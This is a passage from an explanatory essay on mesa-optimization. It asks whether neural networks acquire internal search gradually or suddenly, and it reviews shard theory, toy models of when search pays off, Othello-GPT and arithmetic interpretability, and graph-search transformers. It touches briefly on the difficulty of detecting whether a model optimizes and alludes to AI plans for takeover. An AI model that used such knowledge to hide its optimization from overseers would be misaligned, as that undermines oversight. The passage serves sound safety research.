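The total is $2a$ when $r$ is 0.5, $5a$ when it is 0.8 and $10a$ when it is 0.9. When $r$ reaches 1, the total grows without limit. That threshold is real, but the total climbs steeply before it. Developers who raised $r$ by a hundredth at a time would have plenty of warning, but if each new model raised it by a tenth, the step from 0.9 to 1 would look sudden. On this account, Ruthenis and his critic could both be right about the mathematics and still disagree about how large the steps are.

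The history of AI gives the gradual view some support. One participant listed abilities that people once thought required a core of generality, including logic, mathematics, planning, strategy games, language and art. Engineers have since built systems with each of these abilities, at least in part, without finding such a core. Ruthenis can accept most of that list because he holds that stored modules can do a great deal. But each addition leaves fewer abilities that need general intelligence to explain them.

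### One planner and many drives

Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed, is another account of how planning fits into a mind made of heuristics. According to the theory, training by reward produces many drives, called shards. Each shard forms because some behaviour earned reward in certain contexts, and it becomes active again in similar ones. For example, a person may have one drive that responds to food and another that responds to friends, with no single objective governing both.

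One commenter on *Clarifying mesa-optimization* agreed that a language model playing chess would probably not call an internal optimizer, but expected networks to develop generally useful problem-solving circuits that many different shards call as subroutines. The commenter did not expect these circuits to be Monte Carlo tree search. In reply, the commenter was asked for falsifiable predictions, such as which of these modules GPT-3 should contain.

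Hubinger's maze with the green arrow shows how this could work. A network trained on mazes with an arrow at every exit might acquire separate drives towards arrows and exits. Both drives could use the same path-finding routine to reach different destinations. In a new maze with the arrow in the middle, the network's route would depend on which drive was more active. A researcher who found the path-finding routine would have found real search, but still wouldn't know where the network would go.

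A shared planner could form quickly near the start of training and still gain influence slowly, as one drive after another came to use it. Shard theory supports this slow spread more than it supports any claim about how the planner first appears.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a related distinction between "clean" and "messy" goal-directedness. In the clean case, a system has a goal and separate, general machinery for achieving goals, so one could in principle change the goal without changing the machinery. In the messy case, the system's pursuit of its goals is spread across many heuristics and drives that are hard to separate from its skills. Wentworth's general-purpose search, which accepts any goal as input, is close to the clean end. Hobbhahn and Peigné expect the planning itself to be messy. Shard theory with a shared planner falls in between, since its planning is fairly clean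 but its motives are messy.

A system can pursue a goal effectively even when explicit planning controls only part of its behaviour. Someone may make an explicit plan to get out of debt but still buy most things that week out of habit. If she gradually planned more of her spending, her behaviour would serve the goal more consistently, and no single purchase would mark the change.

### Where the predictions part

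The clearest disagreement is about whether a network uses the same circuits to plan for different tasks. Suppose researchers could disable the circuits that a capable network uses to plan its chess moves. If the network relies on one general planner, its Go and travel planning should also get worse. Hobbhahn and Peigné would expect most of the damage to stay within chess. Widespread damage would be evidence against their view, but it wouldn't show that optimization appears at a threshold, because the shard picture also includes a shared planner. Damage confined to chess would settle even less if the network were a language model, since Ruthenis thinks those models lack the general component anyway.

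The two sides also disagree about how much developers can learn from today's models. Hobbhahn and Peigné hope that researchers will have time to study mesa-optimization before it becomes dangerous, and perhaps to find scaling laws, or formulas, that relate it to model size. Ruthenis expects lessons from systems below the threshold to fail above it. Neither side is confident that a simple detector would work. Hobbhahn and Peigné became more pessimistic about finding a general tool that shows whether a model is optimizing, because the signs may differ between contexts. They also doubt that toy networks will reveal much about large ones, and compare the attempt to studying how babies plan hand movements to understand how adults would plan to take over the world.

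Many observations fit both views. Hobbhahn and Peigné accept that behaviour can jump sharply even while the underlying mechanisms improve smoothly, so a sudden rise in a test score doesn't refute their view. A network with a weak version of Ruthenis's general component would also look much like the messy stack they describe from the outside.

Ruthenis and his critic discussed how to test for generality directly. Ruthenis considered training a model only on text from before a certain date and asking it to make the discoveries that followed. He thought that if the gap were only a few years, the model might succeed by combining known ideas from distant fields that no single person had mastered. Covering the gap from 1940 to 2020, however, would take a genius, so most people would fail the test too. He granted that an interval in between might work but doubted that anyone could identify it.

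The critic suggested removing a whole field, such as complexity theory, from the training data, then giving the model the problems that originally motivated it and seeing whether the model could reinvent the field. Testing a series of models this way would be more informative than testing one. If optimization increases gradually, each model should recover somewhat more of the missing field than the last. If there is a threshold, the models should only recombine what they already have until one begins to build new theory.

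## The case that networks stay collections of heuristics

Some researchers doubt that training pushes a network towards any kind of search, an assumption mostly shared by people who expect a sudden transition and people who expect a gradual one. They think a bigger network will learn more and better heuristics, and may never benefit much from a procedure that generates options and compares them. If so, there would be no transition to an optimizer, either sudden or gradual.

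### Short programs and fast programs

People who argue that networks stay collections of heuristics mainly dispute the argument by Hubinger and colleagues that a search procedure takes less space to describe than a policy that specifies what to do in every situation. Search saves the most space when situations differ in detail but share a structure, as chess positions do, and it saves none if the right answers are random.

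Training could favour compressed policies for several reasons. A network has a limited number of weights, and the loss often includes a penalty on large weights. Even without that penalty, neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data.

The paper's toy model shows when search is worth its cost. Suppose that a task consists of $N$ situations, each needing its own policy, and that training can do $P$ units of optimization in total, where one unit halves the number of options still open. Building a procedure that does $x$ units of search every time it runs uses up $f(x)$ of the total, and training divides the rest among the situations. Each situation then benefits from

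$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

units, and the model assumes that training arrives at the $x$ that makes this largest. When $N$ is large, each situation's share of the tuning is small, but every situation still gets the whole of $x$. Varied tasks therefore favour search.

Hubinger and colleagues don't specify $f(x)$, the amount of the budget it takes to build $x$ units of search. Its shape determines how abruptly the best amount of search rises as tasks become more varied. If $f(x) = 10x$, it is best to build no search for fewer than ten situations and to use the whole budget on search for more than ten. If $f(x) = x^2$, the best $x$ is $N/2$, where $N$ is the number of situations, so it rises steadily until the budget runs out. However, the model only covers differences between tasks, not how a network changes during training.

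Hubinger and colleagues argue that a penalty on running time should favour heuristics, because training works them out in advance. They conjecture, speculatively, that neither the smallest nor the shortest logic circuit that solves a problem can be a learned optimizer.

### Search on a fixed budget

Most networks have no penalty on running time, because a forward pass takes the same amount of computation whatever the network does with it. Ivan Vendrov bases his case against learned search on this fixed budget.

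Vendrov thinks the compression argument uses the wrong measure of simplicity. Theoretical work usually uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does the job. This measure ignores running time, so a fast program has no advantage over a slow one of the same length. Vendrov suggests that people find it natural because programmers' time is expensive and computer time is cheap. Programmers therefore look for the shortest program that works, which is often a search. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs an average of 3,628,800 shuffles to sort ten distinct items.

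Vendrov imagines a network that can take 50 sequential steps, each with 100 million multiplications and additions, and has 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Gradient descent looks for the weights that give the best answers within those limits. If the network uses half of its computation on options it then rejects, only half is left for anything else. In Vendrov's view, being a shorter program doesn't make up for this, because gradient descent selects only weakly for short programs, if at all. He believes that networks generalize because training favours small weights, which isn't obviously the same as favouring short programs.

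A commenter replied that the two might be nearly equivalent. By their calculations, a network that computes fewer independent features has more directions in which its weights can change without raising the loss, and training reaches such solutions more easily. Vendrov answered that a proof of rough equivalence would change his mind.

Vendrov also lists exceptions. Some environments, such as randomly generated mazes, have so few regularities that heuristics offer no shortcut. Search would then have little or no disadvantage, and even a slight preference for simplicity could be enough to favor it. Evolution is another exception because it shapes a brain only indirectly, through a genome that has to be compact, whereas gradient descent sets every weight directly. He therefore doesn't think the human case tells us much about current training, though he allows that future methods might have a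 similar bottleneck, for example if many computers trained one network over slow connections.

His argument also allows for goal-directed behaviour without search. A thermostat compares the temperature with a target and switches the heating on or off without searching through alternatives. A network might contain far more elaborate controllers of this kind. In a discussion of his post, Vendrov agreed that systems can be more or less search-like, with the thermostat near one end of the range and depth-first search, which follows each route to its end before trying the next, near the other. He predicts that gradient descent will produce something closer to the thermostat. This is compatible with the view that search increases gradually, as long as it doesn't increase very far.

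Vendrov, the critic who asked Wentworth why engineers can't shrink GPT-3 by a factor of ten, later revised part of his view. He still thinks the compression argument is wrong for current training methods. But Wentworth's point that a planner can generate its own heuristics by dropping constraints persuaded him to expect algorithms like A* inside networks despite their overhead, and he added them to his list of exceptions. This is a large concession because his original argument works best against a search that enumerates options blindly, and a planner with good heuristics wastes much less computation.

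A later study suggests that the amount of computation a network can do matters less than whether its training problems fit within that limit. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave transformers points joined by lines and asked which points were connected, directly or through others. They proved that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve the problem exactly when connected points are at most $3^L$ steps apart, because each layer can triple the distance covered. Two layers can cover 9 steps and three can cover 27. Ten layers would cover 59,049 steps, compared with 10 for ten rounds of breadth-first search.

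Ordinary two-layer transformers nevertheless learned a heuristic. Ye and colleagues trained them to judge whether two points in a random 20-point graph are connected, and they scored almost perfectly on new graphs of the same kind. They scored close to zero on graphs made of two separate ten-point chains, although no two points in a chain are more than nine steps apart, a distance two layers can trace. The theory attributes this failure to the training data. Some of the random graphs contained connections too long for two layers to trace. Guessing that two points are connected if each has many neighbours helps on those graphs, so training strengthened that heuristic. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with such long connections, the transformers learned the exact algorithm.

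In a one-layer version of the simplified network, the two methods also competed. Both grew stronger at first, then the algorithm kept growing while the heuristic weakened. This is a counterexample to the idea that a network with few layers will always learn heuristics rather than a clean algorithm. However, the algorithm isn't search by the 2019 definition, because it works out all the connections together and doesn't rank any candidates.

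### Planning made of heuristics

In *(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is* (2024), a LessWrong post, the pseudonymous writer Sodium defines a heuristic as any simple, local and understandable function that a network learns from its training data. One heuristic might detect a dog's ears and snout and raise the network's estimate that an image shows a dog. Another might respond to "Michael Jordan" by recording that he is a professional basketball player. Sodium guesses that a single forward pass combines between a thousand and a million heuristics, and that networks generalize by combining them in new ways. With less confidence, Sodium adds that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them could be enough for human-level AI and beyond.

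In the post, Sodium accepts that language models may search or plan, and claims only that heuristics carry out the planning. This sense of "heuristic" is much broader than the one that distinguishes heuristics from search. The rule "if a neighbouring cell is marked, mark this one too" is simple, local and easy to understand, and enough copies of it in successive layers carry out breadth-first search. A maze network could switch from the hand rule to breadth-first search halfway through training, even abruptly, and Sodium could correctly call it a bag of heuristics before and after, so the thesis doesn't rule out a sudden transition.

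Sodium concedes that a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce any computation, which makes some versions of the hypothesis impossible to refute. Sodium falls back on the claim that people will be able to understand the individual heuristics. That claim could turn out to be false, but it is irrelevant to whether the heuristics together perform a search. The same difficulty comes up with chess. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found a network that represents its own future moves. Sodium isn't sure whether the network learned to look ahead in general or memorized many patterns several moves long, and thinks a set of heuristics could describe either.

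*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) uses a narrower definition, under which a cue is a heuristic only if it helps to predict a model's answer without fully implementing the correct rule. By that standard, a network that runs a complete breadth-first search has more than heuristics. The paper also warns that explaining a model's answers as a combination of heuristics doesn't uniquely identify the mechanism the model uses.

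Sodium quotes an earlier, bolder prediction by Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher. Shah expected the heuristics in AI systems to become more general as the systems grew more powerful, but never to separate naturally into an objective, a model of the world and a search. If he is right, there is no transition, at least to the kind of search that can be given any goal. Researchers could disprove the prediction by finding the part of a network that holds its objective, replacing it, and showing that the network plans just as skilfully for the new goal.

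### Local rules in an Othello network

In 2024 the best-known evidence for a bag of heuristics came from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change owner. Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 25 million weights, learned from lists of random legal moves to predict which moves were legal with more than 99% accuracy. It never received a picture of the board, but small classifiers called probes, trained on its internal activations, could identify which squares were empty and which player held each of the others.

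Lin and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, found that the network tracks the Othello board using many rules tied to particular squares, rather than the one short procedure a programmer would apply after every move. For example, one neuron responds when a player has just moved to A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4, and it pushes the network towards treating B4, C4 and D4 as that player's. The rule doesn't cover the same arrangement anywhere else on the board. It can also misfire when one of the discs belongs to the other player, and later layers then correct the mistake.

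Other neurons detected arrangements that make a move legal. Neurons in three of the eight layers detected about 75% of the 1,036 such arrangements almost perfectly. When the team switched off one of these neurons in the middle layers, the probability of the move it promoted fell by only 1.5% on average, and the probabilities of other moves hardly changed. The team thought the network most likely had only a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contained a compact algorithm.

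Later work partly confirmed this. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) tried to predict each neuron's activity with a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board. In the sixth layer, which the network uses to predict legal moves, the trees accounted for at least 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 neurons. Replacing well-predicted neurons with their trees reduced the network's accuracy only slightly, but deleting those neurons seriously damaged its performance.

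Singh and colleagues then silenced the neurons that the trees linked to one arrangement of discs. Outside the centre of the board, the move that arrangement makes legal fell below 1% of its original probability in 7.7% of positions. This happened in only 0.76% of positions where a different arrangement made the same move legal. The tenfold difference shows that the rules work as the trees describe. But in most positions the move's probability didn't fall that far, and they concluded that they were missing other mechanisms. They cite one that another researcher had found, a circuit that carries changes of ownership forward from move to move and isn't rule-based.

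The local rules are also compatible with an accurate model of the board. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that all of them learned the board's layout.

A reader of the 2024 post explained why a transformer might not use the programmer's procedure. To work out which discs a move flips, the procedure needs the finished board from the previous move. But the network finishes every board in the same late layer, so the previous board isn't ready in time for that layer to use it. A bag of approximate rules may be close to the best this architecture can do. Another reader wondered whether much longer training would produce a compact algorithm. Lin and colleagues also pointed out that the network seemed much too large for its task, so it had room for thousands of separate rules that a smaller network might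 have had to merge.

All of this counts against the idea that training reliably finds the most compact solution, but it is much weaker evidence about whether networks learn to search. Othello-GPT was trained on random play and only has to recognize legal moves, not choose good ones. It can do this entirely by checking patterns, so the task never required it to compare one line of play with another.

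### How language models do arithmetic

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, looked for heuristics in four general-purpose language models, using short problems such as 226 − 68. They replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on a different problem and measured how the answer changed. In Llama3-8B, a model from Meta with 8 billion weights, the components they identified accounted for 96% of its performance on these problems. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each later layer were enough to do the calculation.

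Of these neurons, 91% followed a pattern that the researchers could describe, such as responding when the first number was even or when the result lay between 150 and 180. Several neurons can together pick out an answer that none of them identifies alone. Suppose that one neuron promotes every result from 150 to 180, another promotes those ending in 8, and a third promotes those below 165. The only result that all three promote is 158. When Nikankin and colleagues removed all the neurons of one type, accuracy on problems that fitted the type fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. It didn't fall further because the other types still supported the right answer.

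Within a few months, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) attributed the same ability to an algorithm instead. It examined three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, and found that they represent a number as a point on a line together with positions on several dials, which go round once every 2, 5, 10 or 100. To add 35 to 27, a model in effect turns the dials. On the dial of ten, 5 places on from 7 is 2, and on the dial of a hundred, 35 places on from 27 is 62. Deleting the line and dials from a model's representation of a number impaired addition about as much as deleting the whole representation. The dials explained other tasks less well, including whole-number division.

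The two accounts may fit together. A neuron that responds to results ending in 8 could be responding to the dial of ten, and Kantamneni and Tegmark did use the dials to model individual neurons' activity. One team would then have described the neurons by the problems they respond to, and the other by the geometry that makes them respond. If so, whether the model has a bag of heuristics or an algorithm depends partly on which description someone finds more useful.

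More recent work suggests that the heuristics are less scattered than the word "bag" implies. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as word problems and as Python code. A small set of neurons was important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed in another, copying the activity of these shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one corrected most of the errors, including more than 97% of those in addition and subtraction. The copied activity may have carried the answer with it, so the corrections are weaker evidence about what caused the errors. Still, the overlap shows that a model can reuse one set of heuristics for problems that look different.

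These studies have the same limitation as the Othello work, because adding two numbers doesn't require a network to compare alternatives. The models also read a number like 226 as a single symbol, which makes the digit-by-digit method taught in schools hard to apply. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models reading one digit at a time might work differently.

Nikankin and colleagues tracked the heuristics in Pythia-6.9B by examining checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, at intervals of 10,000 steps. The finished model's heuristic neurons appeared gradually. At each earlier checkpoint, those already present accounted on average for 79% of what all the heuristics contributed to the model's accuracy. The researchers found no sign that the heuristics had replaced a different method or were being replaced by one.

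This is direct evidence of gradual development, but it begins at step 23,000, the first checkpoint at which the model was good at arithmetic, so it doesn't show how quickly the first working set of heuristics formed. Any change that took less than 10,000 steps could also have happened between two checkpoints.

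## Whether training can build search in small useful steps

A network can learn heuristics one at a time because each lowers the loss on its own. In a maze-solving network, a rule for avoiding visible dead ends is useful even without other rules. The parts of breadth-first search depend much more on one another. A network that can mark cells all the way to the exit but can't trace the route back has no route to output.

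Hubinger and colleagues use the term reachability for how hard it is for a training process to find a given algorithm. Each step of gradient descent depends only on how the loss changes very close to the current weights, so it can miss an excellent algorithm if all the slightly different ones perform badly. To reach a learned optimizer, training needs a path along which performance improves at nearly every step. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this path may be hard to find, because a large part of an optimization algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. They expect search to be easier to reach in networks that can express more algorithms, and in networks that can store intermediate results and so have more time to finish a computation.

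Gradient descent can build search gradually if each added piece helps a little. If nothing helps until most of the pieces are there, search will either appear late and quickly or not appear at all.

### The cost of the first useful search

The toy model that Hubinger and colleagues use to argue that varied tasks favour search can also show what such a gap would do. In that model, training has a budget of $P$ bits (halvings of the options still open), which grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. It pays $f(x)$ bits to build a network that does $x$ bits of search on every run, and divides the rest among $N$ situations. The best amount of search, $x^*$, makes each situation's total as large as possible:

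$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left( \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x \right), \qquad f(x) \le P$$

The two examples below are illustrative arithmetic and not results from the paper. Both assume 200 situations.

Suppose that $f(x) = 5x^2$. The first bit of search then takes 5 bits of training, and each further bit takes more than the one before. Raising $x$ slightly adds that amount to the sum but reduces the contribution from tuning by $10x/200$ times as much, so more search increases the sum until $x$ reaches 20. When $P$ is below 2,000, it is best to use all the training for search, which gives $x^* = \sqrt{P/5}$. The best amount of search rises smoothly from zero as $P$ grows, reaching 10 bits when $P$ is 500 and its maximum of 20 when $P$ is 2,000.

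Now suppose that training must use 1,000 bits before the network can search at all, and 10 more for each bit of search, so $f(x) = 1{,}000 + 10x$ for any $x$ above 0. Suppose also that the network's limited computation allows at most 20 bits of search. Without search, each situation receives $P/200$ bits. With search, it is again best to put all $P$ bits into it until $x$ reaches 20, so each situation receives $(P - 1{,}000)/10$ bits. Search becomes the better choice when $P$ reaches about 1,053, where $x^*$ jumps from 0 to about 5.3. It then rises to 20 at $P = 1{,}200$.

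| Training budget $P$ | Best $x$ if $f(x) = 5x^2$ | Best $x$ with the fixed cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 14.1 | 0 |
| 1,100 | 14.8 | 10 |
| 1,200 | 15.5 | 20 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 20 |

Performance does not jump when the network switches from heuristics to search at 1,053 bits of training, because both methods provide about 5.3 bits per situation at that point. After the switch, adding one bit in every situation takes 10 bits of training instead of 200. A developer who watched only the score would see progress become twenty times faster, but would not see a jump when the network changed its method.

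Whether the transition is gradual or sudden therefore depends partly on how much of a search training must build before any of it is useful. Marks that spread only two cells from the exit, for instance, would already help a wall-follower that passed nearby.

The model also assumes that training finds the best value of $x$, which gradient descent does not guarantee. This makes no difference with $f(x) = 5x^2$. The first bits given to search help immediately, so a process that always takes the best immediate step follows the same smooth curve. With the fixed cost, the first 1,000 bits given to search would bring no benefit, while every bit given to heuristics would bring a small one. The same process would keep tuning heuristics however long training lasted, and would never gain the 14 extra bits per situation that search offers once $P$ passes 1,200. A high fixed cost could therefore lead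 to a sudden transition or to a permanent collection of heuristics, depending on whether training can keep adding bits to search before they bring any benefit.

Hubinger and colleagues stress that the model rests on questionable simplifications. The value of $N$ depends on how one divides an environment into situations, and they assume that building a search is equally hard for any $N$.

### Long waits on a smooth path

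Even when every small step lowers the loss, the loss can barely change for a while and then fall very quickly. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, worked out why this happens in deep linear networks, which lack the nonlinear operations that ordinary networks apply between layers. These networks can compute only weighted sums of their inputs, so they cannot search, but their layers still have to learn together.

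In the smallest example, a signal passes through a weight $a$ and then a weight $b$, so the network multiplies its input by $ab$. If the correct multiplier is $s$, the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(s - ab)^2$, and gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

$$\frac{da}{dt} = b\,(s - ab), \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = a\,(s - ab).$$

The weights $a$ and $b$ each change at a rate proportional to the other, with time measured in units that depend on the step size. While $b$ is close to zero, changing $a$ hardly affects the output, so $a$ barely moves. Likewise, $b$ barely moves while $a$ is close to zero. This is a simple example of two parts that are useful only together.

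If the two weights start out equal, their product $u = ab$ follows the equation

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2u\,(s - u),$$

and the time it takes to go from $u_0$ to $u_1$ is

$$t = \frac{1}{2s} \ln \frac{u_1 (s - u_0)}{u_0 (s - u_1)}.$$

With $s = 1$, the product takes about 2.2 time units to rise from 10% to 90% of its final value, wherever it started. The time it takes to reach 10% depends heavily on the starting value, and is about 2.4 units if $u$ begins at 0.001 and about 5.8 if it begins at 0.000001. In the second case, the loss stays above 81% of its original value for 5.8 units and then falls to 1% in the next 2.2.

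The equation contains no threshold. For most of the wait, $u$ doubles about every 0.35 units, so a researcher who measured it directly would see steady exponential growth. This growth barely shows in the loss because doubling a very small number makes little difference to the output.

A larger linear network has one such product for each independent pattern that links inputs to outputs, and it learns the stronger patterns first. A pattern a quarter as strong takes four times as long, about 8.8 units, to rise from 10% to 90%. The loss can therefore fall in steep drops separated by plateaus.

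Saxe and colleagues got exact solutions by assuming uncorrelated inputs and specially chosen starting weights. The solutions also roughly matched simulations of linear networks that started from small random weights. A nonlinear network behaved similarly on the same task, but Saxe and colleagues cautioned that this similarity probably depends on the problem.

Later researchers have found similar plateaus in other networks. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes how training from very small weights passes through a series of saddle points, where the loss is almost flat but still decreases in some direction. The network seems to become more complex from one saddle point to the next. Mathematicians have proved this for some linear networks and for two-layer nonlinear networks on specific data, but not for the entire course of training in deeper networks.

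*Position* (2025) discusses a linear model whose inputs are ready-made skills. The model learns each skill along an S-shaped curve, starting with the most frequent. After researchers calibrated it on the first skill alone, it accurately described how an ordinary two-layer network learned a set of parity tasks, which involve deciding whether the number of ones among certain inputs is odd or even.

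A steep drop in the loss is therefore weak evidence that the network has crossed a gap like the one in the fixed-cost example, because a component that grew smoothly from a tiny start would produce the same drop. A researcher would have to measure the component itself during the plateau to tell the two cases apart.

### A transformer that learns to search a graph

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, trained small transformers on a task that resembles a maze with one-way corridors and no loops. The network reads a shuffled list of arrows between numbered points, a start and a goal, and has to name the next point on a route from the start to the goal. A problem's difficulty depends on its look-ahead, the number of steps the network must search from the start to find out which branch is right.

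The choice of training problems made a large difference. Problems on randomly generated graphs mostly need a look-ahead of one or two steps, and larger look-aheads are exponentially rarer. A six-layer network trained on these problems had low accuracy at a look-ahead of five, although its training data included such cases. Saparov and colleagues then built a balanced set, in which every look-ahead up to 20 was equally common and known shortcuts didn't work. After training on 883 million examples, the same kind of network solved nearly all new problems, including those from the other sets.

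To find out how, they altered the network's attention one link at a time, noted which links affected the answer, and traced the information each of these links relied on. They concluded that the network stores, for every point in the graph, a set of other points reachable from it. Each layer then merges these sets for all the points at the same time. If point 1's set contains point 3, and point 3's set contains point 5, the next layer can add point 5 to point 1's set. This algorithm accounted for almost all the problems they examined in the trained networks, and they did not find it in a network with random weights.

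Merging sets is much more efficient than extending a route by one step in each layer, the comparison Hobbhahn and Peigné used to argue that a fixed number of layers leaves little room for search. Two sets that each reach four steps can combine into one that reaches eight, so the reach can double with every layer. Six layers could take it from one step to 64. In the simplified transformer that Ye and colleagues analysed, the reach can triple with every layer.

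This is a borderline case of search under the 2019 definition. The network has to choose a point next to the start that leads to the goal, but it applies a yes-or-no test and doesn't rank complete routes.

The algorithm can also exist in partial forms. Saparov and colleagues found that their networks often merged smaller sets than they could have, presumably because the training problems never required larger ones. A network trained on look-aheads of up to 12 could also solve problems with look-aheads of 13 and 14, but no higher. Ye and colleagues saw a similar limit in a one-layer network that could in principle have traced three steps, but learned to trace at most two when its training graphs contained no longer connections. Both cases fit the idea that training extends search only as far as doing so helps on the training problems.

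Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks from 14 different random starts for each maximum graph size, using 236 million examples each time. The fraction that learned the task shrank towards zero as the maximum size increased. On graphs of up to 31 points, larger networks reached an early plateau in the loss sooner than small ones, but network size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to learn the task.

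This is roughly what we would expect if search didn't help until much of its machinery was in place, since a network either finds the algorithm or remains stuck with something much worse. A slow start like the one in linear networks could produce the same plateau. Saparov and colleagues analyzed fully trained networks and an untrained one, so their analysis doesn't show whether merging spread through the layers gradually or formed all at once.

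They concluded that future transformers would not solve the search task with standard training, though they said that much larger models, looped networks or a curriculum that moves from easy to hard problems might do better. Their experiments support this conclusion mainly for small networks that must find the next step in a single forward pass. GPT-5.5's success on mazes in *From Pixels to BFS* does not contradict it, because that model could write out its exploration before answering.

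### Problems that give no credit for partial progress

Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, designed a task in which partial progress does not help. A transformer reads a list of lines joining $2n$ points. The lines form either one ring of $2n$ points or two rings of $n$ points each, and the network must decide whether two given points lie on the same ring. When they do, they are always $n$ steps apart.

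Any $n - 1$ lines from the list look the same in both cases. With 14 points, for example, a network must combine at least seven lines to do better than guessing. A network that merges short paths correctly but stops one step too soon therefore has the same loss as one that does nothing useful.

In experiments with transformers of 10 million to 85 million weights, the training needed rose roughly exponentially with $n$. The smallest network failed to learn the task within 100,000 training steps once $n$ reached seven. For a variant with either one ring or three, Abbe and colleagues proved that transformers starting from random weights need an amount of training that grows faster than any power of $n$ to do even slightly better than a trivial guess. The proof assumes an idealised form of gradient descent.

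A deep enough transformer can represent a correct solution to these tasks, so the obstacle is finding the right weights. In the ring task, for example, training cannot reach the weights that implement the algorithm.

Ordinary random graphs are much easier to learn because training rewards partial solutions. When Abbe and colleagues tested a transformer on graphs with 24 points and 24 randomly placed arrows, it judged whether one point led to another with more than 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. They found evidence that it reached this accuracy with heuristics based on features such as how many arrows each point has.

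In the one-layer network of Ye and colleagues, a heuristic competed with the exact algorithm. The two strengthened together only for about the first 200 of 10,000 training steps, while there were still easy connections to learn. Partial credit can therefore start both a search-like algorithm and a competing heuristic, but the algorithm wins only if training on later problems penalises the heuristic.

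Some tasks fall between these extremes. In some theoretical settings, a network learns the relevant features of its input in sequence, and earlier features make later ones easier to find. *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) notes that the largest jump in this sequence determines how long the whole process takes. By that measure, a search algorithm that can be learned in a hundred small steps could be easier to learn than a simpler one that requires a single large jump.

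Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, studied a task that is hard partly because it is so simple. Several arms, each a chain of points, radiate from a central start. A language model is given all the connections in random order and must write out the arm that ends at a given target. The only choice is the first step, since after that the model follows the chain. With five arms, guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Models with standard training do no better than guessing, even on some graphs with only nine points.

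They fail because, during training, a language model sees the correct previous point each time it predicts the next one. It can therefore predict every point after the first step by looking up a single connection. The model learns this shortcut quickly, and the shortcut uses up nearly all the information in the training examples. Only the first step requires working backwards from the target along the whole arm, and no other part of the task teaches the model to do this.

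Frydenlund made the task learnable by hiding or replacing some of the previous points during training. Suppose an arm runs from the start through points 12, 6 and 59 to the target, 2. To predict 59 without seeing 6, the model can trace one connection back from 2. Predicting 6 without seeing 12 takes two connections, and the original task of choosing 12 from the start takes three. Each problem contains the one before it, so the model can lengthen its search one step at a time.

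Frydenlund concludes that the model needs such subtasks to learn the search. In Frydenlund's view, the networks of Saparov and colleagues succeeded on a similar-looking task because small differences in its design supplied the missing subtasks. Their balanced problems came in every length, so a network that could look ahead only two steps could already solve some of them. However, hiding points worked less well as the arms grew longer and more numerous, so subtasks help a model start learning to search but don't guarantee that it will learn to search far.

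### Learning from demonstrated steps and from rewards

Engineers can provide subtasks by training a network on the intermediate steps of a search. Abbe and colleagues found that transformers could learn tasks they could not otherwise learn if the training data included the text to write at each stage. Letting the network write intermediate text without these examples did not help in theory, because training did not favor a useful first step over a useless one.

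Saparov and colleagues trained three-layer networks to continue a depth-first search, which goes back to the last junction whenever a route ends. The networks learned this at every graph size tested, though less easily on larger graphs. Bigger networks needed fewer examples, but each example took enough extra computation to cancel the advantage.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, give a mathematical account of how a network can learn the same procedure. Their transformer has two layers and writes down each point it visits. Two parts of the second layer, called attention heads, propose the next move. The forward head gives a high score to any unvisited neighbour of the current point. The backtracking head gives a lower score to the point from which the search arrived, so the network turns back only when no unvisited neighbour remains.

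Ma and Sojoudi proved that an idealised version of gradient descent strengthens both heads smoothly. Their scores grow with the logarithm of training time, and the forward score grows about twice as fast as the other. The loss on unfamiliar graphs eventually falls as a power of training time. For graphs of 16 points, ten times as much training divides the theoretical limit on the loss by about 8.7.

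Individual decisions can still change abruptly. Ma and Sojoudi tested more than 64,000 decisions on 300 random graphs. The network got most of them right after about 40 units of training time, but it got one group wrong until about 20,000 units. In that group, the current point also had an arrow leading back to where the search had come from, so both heads initially added to the score for turning back. The choice changed when the score for moving forward became larger. A researcher who tested only these cases would see the network suddenly learn to continue its search, although both scores had been growing smoothly.

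The proof gives little evidence about how the parts of the search form, because Ma and Sojoudi supplied most of them in advance. They fixed the first layer, which records where each step came from, and the parts of the second layer that turn attention into an answer. Training adjusted only where the two heads attend. The training data were relabelled copies of one small graph. The starting weights also mattered, because with slightly simpler ones the backtracking head might never become active. In the toy model, supplying these parts in advance corresponds to removing much of the fixed cost before training begins.

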